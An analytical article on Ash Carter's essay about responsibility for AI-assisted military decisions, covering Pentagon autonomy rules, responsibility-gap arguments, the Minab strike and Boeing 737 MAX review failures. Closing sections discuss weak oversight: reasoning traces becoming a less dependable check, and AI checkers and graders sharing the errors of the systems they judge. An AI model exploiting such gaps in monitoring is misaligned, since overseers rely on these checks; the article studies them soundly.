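# Ash Carter's essay "The Moral Dimension of AI-Assisted Decision-Making"

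## The essay and the Pentagon rule behind it

*The Moral Dimension of AI-Assisted Decision-Making* is a ten-page essay by Ash Carter, a physicist and former US Secretary of Defense, on who is responsible when an artificial intelligence system contributes to a grave mistake. It appeared in the Spring 2022 issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. James Manyika edited the issue, whose theme was AI and society. Carter had spent much of his career buying weapons, approving their use and writing rules for them. He described his approach to the ethics of AI as technical rather than legal.

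Carter took his first Pentagon job in 1980. In the 1990s he ran the program that helped post-Soviet militaries protect and reduce the nuclear arsenals they had inherited. As Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second-ranking official, he issued its policy on autonomous weapons in November 2012. He served as Secretary from 2015 to 2017 and tried to bring the Pentagon closer to the technology industry, partly through an advisory board led by Google's Eric Schmidt. He was directing the Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs at Harvard when the essay came out. He died in October 2022.

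Carter argues that neither the novelty nor the complexity of AI excuses a company or a government from blame for immoral results. Any deployment of AI has three components: the algorithm, the data set it learns from or works through, and the application, or the use someone makes of it. For each component, he describes design techniques and checking procedures that reduce moral errors and help to explain them afterward. So in his view, someone who deploys AI without making those efforts has no defense when it goes wrong. He asks only that accountability be "good enough" for the purpose. He expects the benefits of deploying AI to far outweigh the ethical risks, and he wants the US military to be unmatched in its use.

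Carter uses the term "AI" loosely. In his first endnote, he includes machine learning, neural networks, deep learning and even "big data". He excludes artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine as capable as a person at every kind of task, because its meaning is imprecise and its arrival date is elusive. He adds that human immortality might come first. His argument is therefore about tools that people build and apply to particular jobs.

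### Directive 3000.09

Carter begins with a rule he issued himself, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, dated November 21, 2012. It made the United States the first country with a formal policy on autonomy in weapons. The latest published text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, reissued in January 2023.

The directive classifies weapons by whether an operator or the weapon itself selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning a person can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still do other tasks by itself, such as tracking possible targets, drawing an operator's attention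 to them, timing the shot and steering the final approach.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous doesn't depend on how advanced it is. Gregory Allen gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, a decades-old drone that needs no machine learning to count as autonomous, in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The Harpy circles over an area for up to nine hours until it detects a signal that matches its library of enemy radars, then homes in and attacks.

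Semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can be hard to tell apart in the field. A "specific target group" might be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but it cannot be every tank of a given model, so a weapon sent against all tanks of that model would not count as semi-autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a harder case. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the operator's original selection still allows the drones to search for the tanks individually.

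Weapons in both classes must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ..." The directive does not define "appropriate". The omission is deliberate, according to a 2018 US government white paper quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The white paper calls the word flexible because the right level of judgment can differ between weapons and even between functions of the same weapon. The Congressional Research Service adds that human judgment requires people to be involved in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but does not require manual control.

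The rule backs the phrase with more concrete requirements. The weapon must work against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. It must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or seek further input from the operator. Its controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, and the relevant personnel must be able to audit its technology and data sources. Those who authorize or operate the weapon must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

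Every weapon the directive covers must go through ordinary testing and legal review. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, which means placing the weapon in operational use. Before development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. They verify, among other things, that the design allows for appropriate human judgment and accounts for risks to non-targets, and that plans exist for realistic tests. For the second approval, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. By then, testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behavior.

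Many weapons are exempt from review by these officials. The exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons and autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel. They also cover operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed platforms or deployed drones by firing at materiel, such as incoming missiles. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, mines or unarmed platforms. The Deputy Secretary of Defense (Carter in 2012) can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any such waiver.

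When Carter wrote his essay, the review had no track record. Allen reported for CSIS in 2022 that no Pentagon organization had even tried to take a weapon through it, and he took this as perhaps the strongest proof of its rigor. The review may also have gone unused because it was obscure. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, told Breaking Defense that the 2012 text did not explain how to run the review, and that it was not clear whom a program should approach to start one.

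### The "man in the loop"

Having a human in the loop means that a person must approve each engagement before it happens. The directive does not use the phrase, and Carter says this was intentional. He writes that demanding a "man in the loop" would be "technically ignorant and utterly infeasible," because such machines are meant to work faster and more accurately than people can, often while out of contact with them.

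Carter's example is the guided anti-aircraft missile. A seeker in its nose, perhaps a camera or a radar, sends data to an onboard computer, which steers the missile for the last part of its flight or for all of it. Engineers designed and tested the software years earlier, and nobody approves the final turn. Armed forces have used such missiles for a long time, and Carter concludes that the question of "lethal AI" is older than the current alarm about it.

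Carter proposes replacing human approval with "other more practical forms" of human judgment built into the weapon. He doesn't list them there, but presumably he means the techniques in the rest of the essay, in which people exercise judgment earlier, when they design the software, test it, examine its data and decide where to use it.

The missile example doesn't fully support Carter's argument. Under his own directive, a homing missile of this kind is normally semi-autonomous because a person chose the target, and the definition mentions "fire and forget" munitions by name. The missile only steers itself. Few people who want a human in the loop want a person to do the steering; they want a person to choose or confirm the target, which is feasible for some weapons. Just Security cites a 2023 interview with the chief executive of Anduril, a US defense company, about its Altius drone. The drone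 can execute an entire mission by itself, but an operator still makes the final decision to engage or abort.

Carter's argument is stronger when time or communications run out. A crew facing a salvo of missiles may not have time to approve every interception, and an operator cannot approve a drone's strike after the radio link is lost. The directive already exempts supervised defenses against saturation attacks from senior review, but it would require that review for an attack drone that picks its own targets after losing contact.

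### Did the Pentagon rule out autonomous weapons?

Carter opens the essay by recalling that people often asked him, when he was Secretary of Defense, whether there would be autonomous lethal weapons. He told them no, the department would not use "truly autonomous systems" to apply lethal force. He then presents the 2012 directive as the official policy, which he drew up while imagining how he would explain bystanders' deaths to the press. A reader would conclude that the directive forbids such weapons.

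The Pentagon rule does not ban any class of weapon. The Congressional Research Service wrote in March 2026 that, "[c]ontrary to a number of news reports", US policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons. Allen had made the same point for CSIS four years earlier. The Pentagon can develop and use a weapon that meets the rule's standard and receives the necessary approvals.

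Other defense officials have made the same error as Carter. Allen quotes an Army colonel, then responsible for counter-drone requirements, who said in 2021 that existing policy required a human within the decision cycle. The four-star general in charge of Army Futures Command said much the same two months later. A Defense Department official repeated the error in June 2026, telling NOTUS for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

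Carter's own public remarks may have added to the confusion. In a 2016 interview, published as Breaking Defense's *Killer Robots? ‘Never,’ Defense Secretary Carter Says*, he said that "there will never be true autonomy" when the military uses force, because "there'll be human beings". The reporters added the words "(in the loop)" that follow in the printed quotation, so what Carter said is consistent with his later dislike of the phrase. His undated remarks in GZERO Media's *Ash Carter Explains How the U.S. Military Uses Autonomous Weapons* are harder to defend. Describing "the way the directive reads", he says that there will not be autonomous weapons and that a human being will always take part in the decision, but the directive contains no such provision.

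The most charitable reading of Carter's promise depends on the word "truly". In the 2016 interview he compared an autonomous system to a subordinate commander. Superiors set things up in advance and give orders that keep the operation within the laws of armed conflict and American doctrine, and the subordinate then acts on what it finds. On that model, a weapon is truly autonomous only when nobody has set its task and its limits. The promise is then consistent with both the directive and Carter's attack on the "man in the loop" a page later, which is otherwise hard to reconcile with the promise. The promise could also be read as a statement of what he intended to do while he was in charge. Events have not contradicted it. As of July 2026, Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had deployed an offensive fully autonomous weapon, though the Pentagon had not directly denied doing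 so.

But the charitable reading makes the promise narrower. The promise would then not exclude a drone that finds and kills enemy soldiers by itself inside a zone that a commander has marked out. The directive would class such a drone as autonomous and could permit it after review. Most of the people who asked Carter the question probably had this kind of drone in mind.

The mismatch also makes the techniques that Carter recommends in the rest of the essay more important. They would have been a backup safeguard under a ban, but with no ban, the safety of these weapons depends on how well people design, test and review them.

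### The rule since Carter wrote

The Pentagon reissued the directive three months after Carter's death. An official quoted by the Department of Defense called the new version "a clarification, not a major change", and it kept the human-judgment standard. It updated the list of reviewers, because one of the posts named in 2012 no longer existed, and set up a working group to support them. It also required AI in weapons to follow the ethical principles that the department had adopted in 2020. Allen had raised the question of whether a weapon would have to go back through senior review every time its machine-learning model was retrained. Under the new version, a previously approved weapon needs a fresh review only if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved.

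The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days to update the directive again and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September, but the Pentagon appears to have published no new version by the start of December 2026. Congress may learn of one before the public does, because a law passed for fiscal 2024 requires the Secretary to notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days.

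It is not yet clear what the update will contain. The memorandum tells agencies to adopt AI faster and remove unnecessary barriers. It also calls for the revised directive to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Michael Horowitz, who led the Pentagon office in charge of the 2023 revision, writes that people already expected an update and that the pace of technical change justified one, but that its worth depends on its substance.

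Congress could write parts of the rule into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defense bill adopts the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and, unlike the directive, tries to spell out what it involves. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that human operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or end its operation, and switch to manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The draft would also make the existing review process legally required, create a repository of failures and near misses, and prohibit using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

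The Senate provisions would not ban autonomous weapons, and the Senate committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House committee's version is less detailed and defers more to the Pentagon, instructing it to update the directive with many of the same issues in mind. Liang described the Senate provisions' chances of final passage as uncertain. Their effect would also depend on funding, because the Pentagon's operational testing office would have to ensure that the weapons work as expected, and this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

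### Weapons and advice

The directive applies only to weapons, and much military AI is software that advises people. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes tools for uses including intelligence analysis, planning and predictive maintenance, and many of these tools support decisions. A decision-support system may recommend or rank targets while leaving the formal decision to a person.

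Suppose such a system proposes a building as a target, an officer approves it, and a guided bomb destroys it. A person selected the target, so the bomb is at most a semi-autonomous weapon and needs no senior review. Under the usual reading, the software that proposed the building is not a weapon, even if the officer had only a minute to consider its recommendation. Just Security cites the war in Iran as evidence that AI already automates or advises on steps before and after anyone fires a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing the gap by treating the software that links those steps as a weapon system in its own right.

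Carter's title phrase, "AI-assisted decision-making", includes advice to a human user. He wants the same scrutiny of algorithms and data whether a program guides a missile or recommends a target to an officer.

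## Who answers when an AI-assisted decision goes wrong

Carter wants this scrutiny because he thinks somebody must be able to answer for an AI system's mistakes. Carter's argument has six steps:

1. An airstrike aimed at terrorists or enemy fighters kills innocent bystanders. The next morning the Secretary of Defense tells reporters that it is tragic, but the machine did it. The public would rightly find this answer unacceptable and immoral.
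2. People are going to use AI anyway, in more and more applications. No technology is perfect, so some of its errors will be terrible.
3. The practical question is what counts as a good reason to excuse the people who designed and sold the system, or to soften their penalty.
4. That question is much older than AI. People have long worked out such excuses in courts, product warranties, corporate disclosures and press conferences, and they accept that "good" can only mean "good enough". An AI system therefore needs accountability that is good enough for its purpose.
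5. Engineers and users can provide it. Even when nobody can trace how an algorithm reached its answer, they can check its design, its data and its use.
6. Occasional tragedies are therefore defensible if people made these checks with care. It is indefensible to skip the checks, or to use AI for an inherently immoral purpose.

Carter had already used the press conference example in a 2018 lecture, published by the Belfer Center as *Shaping Disruptive Technological Change for Public Good*, where he said he would be "crucified" for blaming the machine. He expected the same excuse to fail for the designer of a driverless car that kills a pedestrian, because judges will insist on "an accounting of human responsibility".

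Carter's demands softened between the lecture and the essay. In 2018 he had little patience with engineers who said that nobody could trace their algorithm's decisions, and he said they had better redesign it if they wanted anyone to adopt it. By 2022 he accepted that "literal transparency" is "completely impractical" for such algorithms. The fifth step fills the gap this leaves in his argument, because people who can't explain how a system reached its answer can still show how carefully they built, tested and used it.

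### Diligence as an excuse

Carter's test is close to the law of negligence. Broadly, someone who causes harm is negligent if they failed to take reasonable care, and the harm alone doesn't prove negligence. Under strict liability, they would have to pay however careful they had been. Carter writes that blaming the final vendor or user is unreasonable "unless negligence can be shown", and he expects a good checking process to reduce the innovator's liability at least partly. He also requires more care when the stakes are higher, with little needed for software that places advertisements and a great deal for software that helps to use force.

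In a negligence case, a court decides whether the care taken was reasonable. Carter wants government to help certify that companies meet industry standards for AI, which would give commercial products some outside review. He names no equivalent for the Pentagon, which would judge its own diligence after an airstrike.

In an endnote, Carter calls the excuses "full disclosure", "opt in/opt out", "anonymity" and "it is impossible with such complicated systems" much more dubious than real efforts to prevent harm. He rejects informed consent because few people can understand everything they are agreeing to, so a company that abuses personal data shouldn't be able to cite its victims' supposed consent. He considers promises of anonymity weak because AI can almost always identify people. None of these excuses would help a government that had bombed bystanders, who had not consented to anything.

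The excuse that matters most in war is that an AI system was too complex for anyone to prevent its error. Carter agrees that usually nobody can reconstruct such a system's reasoning, and that many engineers work on the system over many years. But he argues that they still had a way to prevent the error.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think we cannot fairly hold anyone responsible for what certain machines do. The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. The operator of an ordinary machine is responsible if it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't, but a machine that keeps learning after delivery fits neither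 case.

Matthias imagines a Mars rover that films the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses those records to choose its route. The rover drives into a hole, though its operator never told it to. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the rover acted on data it had collected after landing. The error may not be a defect, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias doesn't think a human supervisor would always solve the problem, because the machine may have more information than its operator or work too fast for anyone to follow.

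In a footnote, Matthias allows that a company selling a self-adjusting elevator might still be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. Carter similarly judges people by the decisions they did control, such as whether to build the system, how to test it and where to use it. Freezing a system after training also narrows the responsibility gap, because testers can then examine the same version that soldiers will use.

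Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. There was no targeting error. The aircraft had reasons of its own, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, but Sparrow finds problems with blaming anyone here:

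- The programmers may have warned the buyer that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. More importantly, they couldn't predict or control the choices of a machine that learns from experience.
- The commander accepted a risk by sending the aircraft, much as an officer accepts that some artillery shells will miss. But a shell doesn't choose its target. Once a machine really does, Sparrow thinks it is unfair to blame the commander for the choice.
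- Nobody can punish the machine, because punishment requires suffering of a kind that people would take seriously.

Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, which he considers the least respect we owe an enemy. He concludes that deploying autonomous weapons would be unethical.

Sparrow's conclusion applies to machines far more independent than the ones Carter discusses. Sparrow accepts that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray, and Carter sets aside artificial general intelligence. A guided missile or a program that ranks targets doesn't have its own reasons for killing prisoners.

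### Replies to the gap

Even for more independent machines, the commander may be easier to hold responsible than Sparrow suggests. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act for themselves but are too young to bear full responsibility. In *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) use the same comparison to argue against him. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and made them fight. Simpson and Müller have no doubt that Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings those children carried out. It is negligent to give a weapon to someone who isn't competent to use it, and they argue that the same applies to a machine. The blame will usually reach senior officers and politicians.

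This seems right to me as far as it goes, but it works best when the people in charge could foresee unjust killings.

 A commander who cannot predict each shot can still usually decide whether to launch a weapon, where to send it and for how long.

Simpson and Müller accept a narrower gap. Suppose a bridge collapses in a once-in-300-years flood. If strengthening it against such a flood would have wasted resources, nobody is to blame for the deaths. They call the reliability a system ought to achieve its "tolerance level". Regulators must set a proper level for a weapon, engineers must build to it, and commanders must stay within the limits on its use. If they all do, the weapon may still kill some civilians without anyone being to blame.

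The tolerance level resembles Carter's "good enough", but Simpson and Müller specify how good that has to be. Civilians must face a lower risk of unjust death than they would from an all-human force, and the risk must be as low as technology allows. Carter makes no such comparison, so his standard, read literally, could excuse a team that made every check and still fielded a system that killed more civilians than the people it replaced. Careful testers ought to notice this and stop, but Carter doesn't make it a condition.

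### Has AI created a new ethical puzzle?

Carter writes that the press sometimes claims AI raises qualitatively new ethical quandaries, but that "no such cases have been found to date." He compares AI to nuclear weapons, which brought a new capacity for mass destruction but remained subject to the old principles of just war. He says a truly new puzzle would have to be one that neither expert scrutiny of the technology nor existing moral principles could resolve.

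Blameless disasters are older than AI, so the responsibility gap may not be new. Matthias himself describes a rover that cannot learn. A technician on Earth steers it into a hole during a Martian sandstorm because visibility is poor and radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the cost. In *Responsibility gaps and technology*, Oimann and Tollon argue that the recent debate corresponds to older disagreements about responsibility, including how much reactions such as resentment and gratitude matter.

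Still, Carter's test is very hard for any puzzle to pass, because moral principles are general enough that someone can nearly always apply one. Philosophers still disagree about how to apply them here. Frequency matters too, because AI could make a rare, tolerable problem routine without raising any new principle. Sparrow accepts that wars have always included some accidents for which nobody is responsible, but he objects to a weapon that typically leaves nobody to hold responsible.

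### When everyone was careful

If everyone made the checks Carter recommends and civilians still died, the outcome would be defensible by his standard, and nobody would deserve blame. He doesn't say what the government would then owe the families. "We followed our procedures" is a better answer than "the machine did it", but it may not satisfy the families much more.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that blameless people can still owe an answer. He borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. It would be callous for the driver to call it bad luck and walk away. The parents can ask him to explain what happened, acknowledge his part in it and assure them that he took care. Kiener calls this "strict moral answerability". It applies to anyone who causes or contributes to a type of harm they had a duty to guard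 against, even if they took due care.

With AI, this duty could fall on engineers, testers, regulators, users and executives at once. Kiener therefore sees an abundance of responsibility where others see a gap. That creates a practical problem, because nobody can hold all these people to account, and picking out a few would be arbitrary. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome.

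An institution can reduce Kiener's problem by deciding in advance who will answer. Carter already assumes something like this when he has the Secretary face the cameras at the press conference, even though the Secretary neither wrote the software nor, presumably, picked the target. Carter's argument works best if blame and accountability are separate, so that diligence can clear individuals of blame while the department still has to explain the deaths and bear the consequences. Without that distinction, the sixth step of his argument would let the Secretary avoid the questions that the first step requires him to answer.

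### Why human approval may not be enough

A Defense Department official told NOTUS in June 2026 that operators and their commanders are responsible for using AI tools lawfully, and that the responsibility does not lie "within the software itself." Carter would agree that the software is no excuse, but he would also examine the work of the companies that build the tools and the people who maintain the data, whom the statement doesn't mention.

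The statement also puts a lot of responsibility on the operator, who may have had little chance to spot a mistake. Sparrow gives the example of a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to label other aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot makes the final decision to shoot but has to trust the label, and Sparrow asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if the label is wrong. An officer who approves a recommended target is in a similar position if the only available evidence is the data that produced the recommendation, since the officer can then put a name to the decision but add little judgment to it.

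People may also defer to a machine when they could have questioned it, which is called automation bias. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn examined how advice from people or AI systems affected the answers of 9,000 adults in nine countries who were asked to identify aircraft. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance leveled off among those with the most. The results suggest that a short introduction to an AI tool could make its users too trusting, though they may not apply to trained officers because the participants were members of the public.

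Human decisions were hard to examine before AI as well. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* makes this point in defense of the technology.

According to *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), it was always difficult to reconstruct choices that people made under stress, with imperfect information and fading memories. An AI system can record the information it considered and the options it rejected, and investigators can use that record to hold a commander to account. For that purpose, the record should also show what the commander saw and how long they had to decide.

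### The strike on a school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit a girls' school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article that draws on press reports, states that two Tomahawk missiles struck the school and its grounds. Estimates of the dead range from 150 to 175, including at least 123 children. NOTUS reported that the school had been labeled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data.

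How the mistake happened is much less certain. Erfan relays a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review said that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed. The newsletter's headline goes too far, because the Pentagon has not publicly blamed AI and the officials named it as only one of several factors. An outdated record could have misled human analysts in the same way if nobody had checked it.

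NOTUS reported that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped US forces carry out 1,000 attacks in the war's first 24 hours. That averages about one attack every 86 seconds, but many teams may have worked in parallel, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school. It also doesn't show that Claude had any part in selecting the school as a target.

The Pentagon had not released its own review of the strike by September 20, when Erfan's article appeared. Its investigation began in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The Jerusalem Post also relays a CNN report that the military delayed a related intelligence review. Lawmakers demanded the investigation's findings on July 13 (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from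 probe of Iran school strike*).

If the officials' account is right, Minab is not a case of a responsibility gap, because people decided to cut the staff and rely on the software. Carter tells auditors to look for outdated data, so by his standard the failure would be indefensible whether or not an officer approved the target. If the investigation instead shows that everyone checked carefully, the same standard might excuse them. The public cannot tell which is true until the Pentagon publishes its investigators' findings.

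## Building checks into the algorithm and its design

Anyone investigating an AI-assisted strike would want to know why the software gave the answer it did. Carter concedes that they usually can't find out, because the answer combines an enormous number of tiny calculations that nobody can separate afterward. Tracing a fault to a person is not much easier, because so many people helped write the software.

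Researchers have made some progress on tracing the calculations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic mapped some of the internal steps one of the company's models took to reach particular answers. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, they could see it arrive at Texas before it produced "Austin". Their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so an investigator can't count on it, and Carter's "usually" is still accurate. The reasoning that models write out is also becoming a less dependable check. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without it.

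Carter therefore looks for safeguards that don't require anyone to explain each answer.

### Ethics as a condition of sale

One safeguard is to make ethics a design criterion from the start, alongside speed and accuracy. Carter admits this may take substantial new ideas. He wants the federal government, including the Pentagon, to pay for the basic research, because he expects companies to spend too little on it "until some terrible wrong occurs." He also wants buyers to press for ethical design. In his experience, specialists often say at first that something can't be done, but they usually find a way once a customer requires it or gives it weight when comparing bids.

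Carter gives no example of an ethical criterion, and writing one is the hard part, because a buyer can only reward what it can measure. "Respect civilian life" is too vague for a contract. The Pentagon could instead require that a target-recognition program mistake no more than one civilian truck in 10,000 for a missile launcher, under stated conditions of weather and camouflage. This requirement leaves out much of what people mean by ethics, but engineers can design for it and testers can check it. Setting it also requires someone to decide how many real launchers the program may miss to spare the trucks.

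Giving ethics some weight in a competition is weaker than requiring it, because a bidder can make up for a poor ethics score on price or speed. Both measures depend on the buyer caring about ethics. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual defense authorization act, quotes an AI strategy memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January. Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what people intend. A contractor who read that would have little reason to spend an extra year on ethical safeguards.

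### The two-person rule

Carter also recommends process control, or rules about who checks an algorithm and how. His model is the custody of nuclear weapons. Engineers fit the bombs with elaborate coded locks to prevent misuse, and two people qualified in the same specialty must be present whenever anyone repairs, moves or touches a bomb. Even as Secretary of Defense, Carter was not allowed to be alone with one. The safeguards overlap because nobody could list every way the custody of tens of thousands of weapons might fail. Carter writes that he was in awe of how well they worked during the collapse of the Soviet Union, which had controlled one of the two largest arsenals.

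For AI, Carter proposes established design principles, redundant safeguards and two or more checkers with equal training and qualifications. He compares this to the testing the Food and Drug Administration requires before a vaccine is released, and thinks qualified review should be the industry standard. Such a process would prevent errors and also produce the evidence of diligence that his argument relies on.

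The comparison with nuclear custody has limits. The two-person rule mainly guards against one person's malice or carelessness, which a colleague with the same training is well placed to notice. But software faults often come from an assumption that a whole team shares, and a second checker with the same training is likely to make it too.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Carter's cautionary example is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner model that had two crashes within five months. He writes that a review process like the one he recommends was "apparently compromised", that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) supposedly failed to check the aircraft's new flight characteristics thoroughly, and that the aircraft's software did not follow an established requirement to use two sensor inputs. He is broadly right about the FAA, but the other two claims need correcting.

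The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. The aircraft had new flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The aircraft carried two sensors that measured the angle at which the wing met the air, but MCAS used only one at a time, alternating between flights. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the angle was too steep, MCAS pushed the nose down and could keep doing so while the pilots struggled to raise it.

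On October 29, 2018, MCAS activated more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610 before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, another false reading triggered it on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people.

MCAS was not AI. Engineers had programmed it to act when certain readings passed fixed thresholds, and they could have worked out in advance what it would do with a bad reading. We can learn a lot about review from this case, but nothing about opaque algorithms, because the reviewers failed with software far easier to understand than a neural network.

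Boeing also had no two-sensor requirement to drop for MCAS, because its hazard assessment had not rated an unwanted activation as dangerous enough to require a backup sensor. That rating depended on the assumption that pilots would recognize the problem and respond within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing never told the FAA about this result, because no specific rule required it to. The company had already built a version of MCAS for an Air Force tanker that used at least two sensors.

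The checkers were not independent either. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing, where authorized employees acted on its behalf. The FAA at first kept approval of the two main safety analyses covering MCAS, but it delegated that too in the last few months before it certified the aircraft. In December 2015, one authorized employee asked whether a single sensor failure could cause trouble, but Boeing's experts decided that pilots could manage and that MCAS needed no redesign. An authorized employee had also approved a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system, because Boeing staff feared that calling it new would mean more certification work and pilot training. When Boeing later quadrupled how far MCAS could move the aircraft's horizontal stabilizer, nobody updated the certification plans to describe its wider role.

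Yet the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, and that weaknesses in that process had led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. An unfinished internal FAA review had also found no "noncompliances", according to the House committee.

The parties largely followed the rules, but the rules were inadequate. This is more awkward for Carter than if they had broken good rules, because enforcement alone would not fix the problem. A company that can show it completed every required check may still have been careless, so a court or an inquiry would also have to ask whether those checks could have found the fault.

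### How much another checker adds

Suppose a program contains 1,000 faults and two reviewers, Ann and Bob, each miss 10% of them. Ann misses 100. If Bob's mistakes are independent of hers, he misses 10 of those 100, and 1% of all the faults escape both reviewers. But if Bob shares some of Ann's blind spots, he might miss 50 of those 100, and 5% of all the faults would escape both.

Bob may miss 100 faults out of 1,000 whether or not his misses are independent of Ann's. Even if they aren't independent, he is worth having because he catches half of the faults that Ann misses. But a manager who assumes independence will expect 10 remaining faults when there are 50.

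An extra person with the same training can help. The day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS misfired on the same aircraft during another flight. A third pilot, in the cockpit's spare seat, recognized what was happening and told the crew which switches to use. That supports Carter's case for multiple checkers. The third pilot was a more useful check than another pilot doing the same job would have been, because he didn't have to fight the controls.

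### AI that checks AI

Carter suggests that a "checking AI" could test systems that people can't fully understand. It would run the system on huge numbers of inputs and search the outputs for oddities, revealing design defects without anyone having to trace the calculations. It could also speed up what Carter calls an ethical audit, a documented check for faults that could cause moral harm, so that the audit doesn't delay deployment.

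Most AI systems have too many possible inputs for this search to be "exhaustive", as Carter calls it. Even at 100 by 100 pixels, there are 2<sup>10,000</sup> possible black-and-white images, a number more than 3,000 digits long. The checker has to test a sample of inputs, which works well for common faults. If one input in 10,000 triggers a fault, about 30,000 random trials give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

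Random trials are much less useful against an enemy who is looking for a rare weakness. Carter makes this distinction when he compares the idea to cyber defense. Software can probe a network at random for holes, like a "rat in a maze", but a "jewel thief" studies the defenses and exploits one rare flaw. Military AI has to withstand both random probing and this kind of targeted attack.

The checking AI must also recognize bad answers. If it tends to make the same errors as the system it is testing, it will approve them. The recent evidence on this is not encouraging, though most of it concerns large language models and may not apply to the image-recognition software in a missile.

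*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more of their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When the researchers used one model to grade others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer.

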